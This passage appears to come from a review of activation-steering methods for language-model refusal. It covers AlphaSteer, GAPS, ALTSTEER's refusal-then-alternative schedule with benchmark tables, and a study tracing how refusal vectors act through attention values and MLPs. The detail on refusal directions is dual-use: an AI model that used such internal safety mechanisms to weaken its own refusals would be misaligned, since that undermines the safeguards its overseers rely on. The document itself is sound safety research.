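|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (3, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (2, 0.5) | (0.5, 2) |
| (2, 1) | (1, 4) |

The prompt at (2, 0.5) gets half the push, so the method doesn't need a sharp threshold. Real harmless activations vary at least slightly in nearly every direction, so the method treats the directions where they are smallest as empty. A new kind of harmless request could still have a large component in those directions, which would give the model an unwanted push.

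AlphaSteer had little effect on harmless requests in the tests. The three models answered 91.2%, 95.6% and 79.2% of XSTest's safe questions, at most three percentage points less than without steering, and their accuracy on mathematics stayed within three points of the original. They also refused more than 90% of disguised harmful requests on average. Sheng and colleagues say they do not know whether the method works in larger models or in those trained for long reasoning.

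In *GAPS*, Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026) instead decide separately whether to steer each number in the activations. Their method steers a number only if it differs reliably between wanted and unwanted text and its current value is more typical of unwanted text. Suppose a number averages 4 in unwanted text and 0 in wanted text, with the same spread in both. If its current value is 3, the method pushes it down. If it is −1, the method leaves it alone, whereas an ordinary vector of strength 1 would push it to −5.

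The method was tested on toxic language and unwanted topics, not refusal. In a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model, 6.52% of continuations were toxic without steering. An existing conditional method reduced this to 3.52%, and adding the number-by-number decisions reduced it to 0.48%, with the same limit on the loss of general ability. It is unknown whether refusal steering would benefit as much.

### From flat refusals to alternatives

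Choosing the right requests to steer does not make the refusals helpful, because a flat "I can't answer that" gives no reason and no safer option. *ALTSTEER* (Kwon, Lim and colleagues, August 2026) uses a second direction to change what follows the refusal.

Their refusal direction is the average activation for harmful prompts that the model refuses, minus the average for harmful prompts that it answers. The difference mostly isolates refusal, though the two groups of prompts may still differ in how obvious or severe the harm is.

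The method computes the cosine similarity between the prompt's activation and the refusal direction at every layer, and steers if the average is positive. For example, it would steer if the similarities were 0.3, 0.1 and −0.1, which average 0.1.

A threshold of zero gave the highest accuracy of the five that Kwon and colleagues compared, in both models they tested, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. This result is a better argument for zero than their description of it as a natural threshold that needs no tuning, because refused and answered prompts could both have positive similarities, and zero would then not separate them. At zero, 96% to 99% of the prompts the method selected were harmful, and it selected 77% to 81% of all harmful prompts. If the method had used only the layer where they steer, it would have selected nearly every prompt in Qwen.

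Kwon and colleagues compute the second direction, for alternatives, by running the same harmful prompts with two different instructions. One asks for a short refusal, a reason and a safe alternative, while the other asks for only a short refusal. They subtract the average activation for the second instruction from that for the first, then remove the part along the refusal direction.

The strengths of the two directions change as the model writes. For token i of a reply of up to T tokens,

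refusal strength = a·(1 − √(i/T))

alternative strength = b·(1 + √(i/T))

where a and b are the starting strengths. With the settings for Llama (a = 1.5, b = 1 and T = 512), this gives:

| Token | Refusal strength | Alternative strength |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| 32 | 1.13 | 1.25 |
| 128 | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| 512 | 0 | 2.00 |

The square root makes the change fastest at the start. The alternative strength overtakes the refusal strength after about 20 tokens, roughly the length of an opening sentence. In 200 test replies, the activations' similarity to the refusal direction fell below zero at about token 25, when the model typically moved on to phrases such as "However, I can provide information on".

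GPT-4o judged how often the replies both refused the harmful request and offered an explanation or alternative:

| Test set | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 34.1% → 62.1% | 78.5% → 78.6% |
| AdvBench | 12.9% → 79.0% | 96.0% → 97.7% |
| MaliciousInstruct | 16.0% → 92.0% | 96.0% → 96.0% |
| JailbreakBench | 13.0% → 81.0% | 92.0% → 93.0% |

The gains are large in Llama, but Qwen had little room to improve because it already gave explanations without steering. The overall refusal rate hardly changed in either model, probably because the method mostly selects requests that the model would have refused anyway. ALTSTEER is therefore better evidence that steering can improve how a model refuses than that it can make the model refuse requests it wrongly answers.

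The method had little effect on harmless requests. Llama answered 93.6% of XSTest's safe questions with and without it, while Qwen's share fell from 96.8% to 95.2%. Both models' accuracy on mathematics changed by less than one point.

The alternatives sometimes contained details that could help with the harmful request, and in Llama this happened more often with steering. Even so, steering with the refusal and alternative directions together raised the share of replies with a safe alternative from 22.4% to 61.1%. The alternative direction alone gave 50.0%, and the refusal direction alone gave 23.0%. GPT-4o agreed with most human raters on 91% of judgements about alternatives. Under GPT-4o-mini's stricter judgements, the share of safe alternatives was 51.9%, still far above the 29.9% for the best competing method.

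Kwon and colleagues also compared other schedules with the selection step switched off. When steering switched completely from refusal to alternatives after the first sentence, only 11% to 12% of replies combined a refusal with an alternative, compared with 80% to 96% when the change was gradual. This may be because the model is already about to stop writing by the end of a flat refusal. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that asking the model to rewrite flat refusals may produce better replies, though it requires generating some replies twice.

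### Which parts of the model carry the effect

In *What Drives Representation Steering?* (April 2026), Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha traced how a refusal vector added at one layer takes effect through the later layers in three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters.

Attention has two jobs. It computes weights, which determine how much a token takes from each earlier token, and values, which determine what it takes. The team blocked the effect of steering on one part of the model at a time and counted how often the model still refused 100 harmless requests:

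| Intervention | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary steering | 100% | 97% | 98% |
| Keep attention weights as they were without steering | 97% | 86% | 93% |
| Keep attention values as they were without steering | 43% | 1% | 51% |
| Remove only the vector's direct effect on the values | 65% | 11% | 81% |
| Remove the vector's direct effect on the MLPs | 71% | 47% | 38% |

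Steering therefore works mainly by changing the information that attention passes on rather than which tokens it draws from. The MLPs, the small networks in each layer, also contribute to the effect, especially in Qwen.

An example helps explain why the attention weights matter so little. Suppose a token takes 70% of its information from one token with value 2 and 30% from another with value 4, for a total of 2.6. If steering adds 1 to both values, the total rises to 3.6. With weights of 20% and 80%, the total rises from 3.6 to 4.6. The increase is 1 either way because the weights add up to 1 and the team added the vector at every token. Apart from a rescaling step that the example leaves out, the direct effect on attention is therefore much the same for every request, harmless or harmful.

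Cheng and colleagues also measured how important each connection between components was. When they kept the effect of steering on only 8% to 11% of the connections after the steering layer, they still reproduced 85% of its effect on the model's word choices. They then compared the mean-difference vector with two trained vectors in Gemma and Llama. The vectors had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42, but their important connections were largely the same. When they compared a smaller set of these connections for one vector with a larger set for another, about 90% or more of the smaller set was also in the larger one. So vectors that point in quite different directions can cause refusals through nearly the same parts of the model.

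Setting about 85% of the numbers in each vector to zero in Gemma, 88% in Qwen and 96% in Llama also preserved most of the effect. But the vectors with fewer nonzero numbers are not necessarily more selective, because making the model refuse harmless requests counted as a success in this test.
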